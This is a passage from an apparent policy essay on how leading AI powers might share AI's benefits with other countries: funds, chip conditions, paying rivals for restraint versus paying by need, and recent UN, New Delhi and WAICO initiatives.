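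Few countries can avoid this choice by building their own systems. The United States controls about 75% of the world's computing power for AI, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Other states can either adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or do without and risk falling behind. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) adds that the systems they adopt were often built for very different societies. (The Global Majority is a name for the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live.)

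A country that is cut off may build a substitute if it can. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced chips since 2022. The American chipmaker Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that this helped its competitors attract more customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A small, poor country would not have the option of building a substitute.

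Recipients could protect themselves by using several suppliers, keeping a downloaded model in reserve and insisting on a long notice period before anyone cuts them off. The Paris Peace Forum suggests that middle-sized powers pool their chips, data and staff to build a competitive system together.

These protections weaken the leader's ability to enforce restraint, because a country with a good model in reserve loses less by leaving the treaty. One compromise would let the leader withdraw access only for violations listed in the treaty, and only after a panel of several countries had confirmed the violation. The leader could still penalize a country for racing, but it could not threaten to withdraw access in an unrelated trade dispute.

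### Governments that keep the money

Money is the most flexible thing to share because the recipient can spend it on whatever it needs most. But the government that receives it may spend it on staying in power. Suppose a government needs $20 billion a year to pay its police and officials and collects $25 billion in taxes. If its citizens refused to pay $10 billion of that, it would have only $15 billion and would have to listen to them. With another $10 billion a year from an AI fund, it could ignore the tax strike and still pay its police and officials.

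The fund could avoid this by sending cash directly to people, but it would need a reliable list of recipients and a way to reach them. Payments by phone would miss many of the people who need the money most. Women in Sub-Saharan Africa, for example, are 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. GovAI also points out that people may reasonably object to outsiders deciding how to divide large sums within their country. A government that felt bypassed could block the payments.

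A fund for sharing the gains from AI might work better if it paid most of the money directly to citizens and gave the government a smaller part for roads, power lines and clinics. It could publish every payment so that people could see what their leaders had received. Sharing AI systems needs similar care, because a government that uses a system to deliver benefits might also use it to watch its critics.

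### Conditions that recipients resent

A leader might supply chips only if they contain a device that reports how people use them, which helps prevent misuse. It might also forbid the recipient to train models that compete with the leader's own, but this mainly protects the leader's market. The recipient has good reason to suspect that the reporting requirement does too.

Earlier international agreements have caused the same suspicion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a lasting inequality between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and many of those without them increasingly resent it. Many schemes to transfer green technology under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, came with restrictive patent and licence terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology. GovAI warns that a leader could even restrict trade in a technology that would have spread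 anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

Many governments also had no part in writing the rules for AI. In a UN count of seven recent international AI agreements and initiatives, the G7 countries (seven large, rich democracies) had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. At the UN in September 2026, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

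Recipients would have less reason to resent the conditions if they helped write them and the leading country accepted the same ones. If safety requires a monitoring device in chips, the leading country could put it in its own chips too. It could also drop conditions that only protect its companies, so that recipients could more easily believe the remaining ones are for safety.

### Paying for restraint or paying by need

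Only a few states, most of them rich, could race, and most of the people who need help live elsewhere. Suppose a leader has 100 to share. Rival A has 200 million people and would stop racing in exchange for 50, and rival B has 100 million and would stop for 30. Another 18 countries, with 700 million people in all, are too poor to race. Of the people living in poverty, 95% live in these 18 countries and the other 5% live in A.

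| How the leader divides the 100 | Rival A | Rival B | 18 poor countries | Do the rivals stop racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint first, then the poor | 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The same for each country | 5 | 5 | 90 | No |
| The same for each person | 20 | 10 | 70 | No |
| By number of people in poverty | 5 | 0 | 95 | No |

Paying for restraint gives each person in B more than ten times as much as each person in the poor countries. The other three divisions are easier to defend as fair, but none of them stops the race.

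The poor countries might not want the leader to pay for restraint. Suppose the race brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the fund. Dividing the fund by need would still give them about 81 on average, compared with 20 if the leader pays for restraint. They would prefer restraint only if the catastrophe would do them harm worth more than about 405, on top of the lost money. A catastrophe that killed many of their people could easily be that bad, but a government that doubted the danger would still ask for the money.

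Paying for restraint also gives countries a reason to become a threat. A country that spent 5 on an AI programme and then received 20 for closing it would be 15 better off, and in this example the payment would use up everything left for the poor. The leader could pay only for programmes that existed on a fixed date, but it would then have nothing to offer a serious competitor that appeared later.

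Inspections and penalties could ease the conflict by reducing what A and B require in return for restraint. If they halved that amount, the leader could pay A and B 40 and have 60 left for the poor countries. The two aims also partly overlap. A country that could never win a race might still host a rival's data centres or help enforce export controls, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests using shared benefits to bring states into a coalition for safe AI development. Even then, poor countries in useful positions would benefit more than those with the greatest need.

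### The Oxford framework and the obstacles to it

In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues try to combine fairness with safety. They define benefit-sharing as "the fair distribution of and access to AI's opportunities and gains" under safe conditions. Their framework has three pillars: redistributing the economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what Global Majority countries need before they can benefit. Transferring technology and skills can amount to sharing power, and it can conflict with the third pillar, since some of the knowledge that helps a country build useful systems would also help it build dangerous ones.

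The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes more specific ideas from a workshop that fed into the framework. India could lead a public AI infrastructure, modelled on its national digital payments system, that would offer partner countries computing credits, training and models in many languages. Patent holders could license important AI techniques together, as some drug companies have done with medicines. Countries could form coalitions around a shared need, such as cloud computing or reliable electricity, without first dividing into rich and poor blocs. Global Majority countries could also lead a report on the harm and good that AI systems in use there do.

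*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025), an earlier paper by two members of the framework's team, describes four obstacles. Governments treat AI as a matter of national security and so restrict what leaves the country. Countries are wary of working together because they have no common rules on intellectual property or openness in AI. Private companies lead the field and see little profit in poorer markets. Many of the countries that would benefit most lack the schools, power supplies and regulations to put AI to use.

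They also think competition between the United States and China will shape who receives help, much as it shapes foreign aid. In other fields, gains have often been shared poorly. Countries that provide genetic samples for medical research usually don't get a fair share of the resulting products, including those used in pandemics, and poorer countries have gained little from promises that space exploration would benefit everyone.

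Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with bargaining power should demand better terms. India, for instance, was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. Such demands might help India a great deal, but a small country with few paying customers would need to bargain as part of a group.

### What governments agreed to share in 2025 and 2026

Governments have agreed on several new institutions and statements of principle, but few specific amounts. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel has 40 experts, according to The Tribune's *AI future can't be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026). These bodies can share knowledge and give more countries a voice, but neither is a fund.

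In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a $3 billion fund to help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). If 100 countries divided it equally, each would get $30 million, less than half the estimated $78 million of computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025. In November, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposed development funds for AI through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks.

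In the same month as Guterres's proposal, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's seven themes, which include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, and secure and trusted AI. None of them is a limit on AI development, and the declaration stresses respect for national sovereignty. The Oxford workshop's organisers had wanted the signatories to commit to open models, but the preamble notes only that open-source AI can help "where appropriate".

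China has gone further in building an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's State Council. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its goals include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan were among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

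The day after WAICO's founding ceremony, President Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. If 100 countries took part, each would get 50 on average. This could help a small government train its officials, but it would not enable a country to build advanced AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that WAICO aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no promise by any member to slow its own AI programme in return for a share of the gains.

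Recipients also have reason to doubt that larger promises would be kept. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it.

None of these commitments appears to compensate a rival for holding back. They mainly offer help to countries that could not compete in an AI race. The United States tries to slow China, the one rival that could, by refusing to sell it advanced chips. It could offer to relax those controls in exchange for limits on Chinese AI development. But China might see this as a demand for concessions to get goods it could once buy freely, and the chips would make it a stronger competitor if the deal later collapsed.
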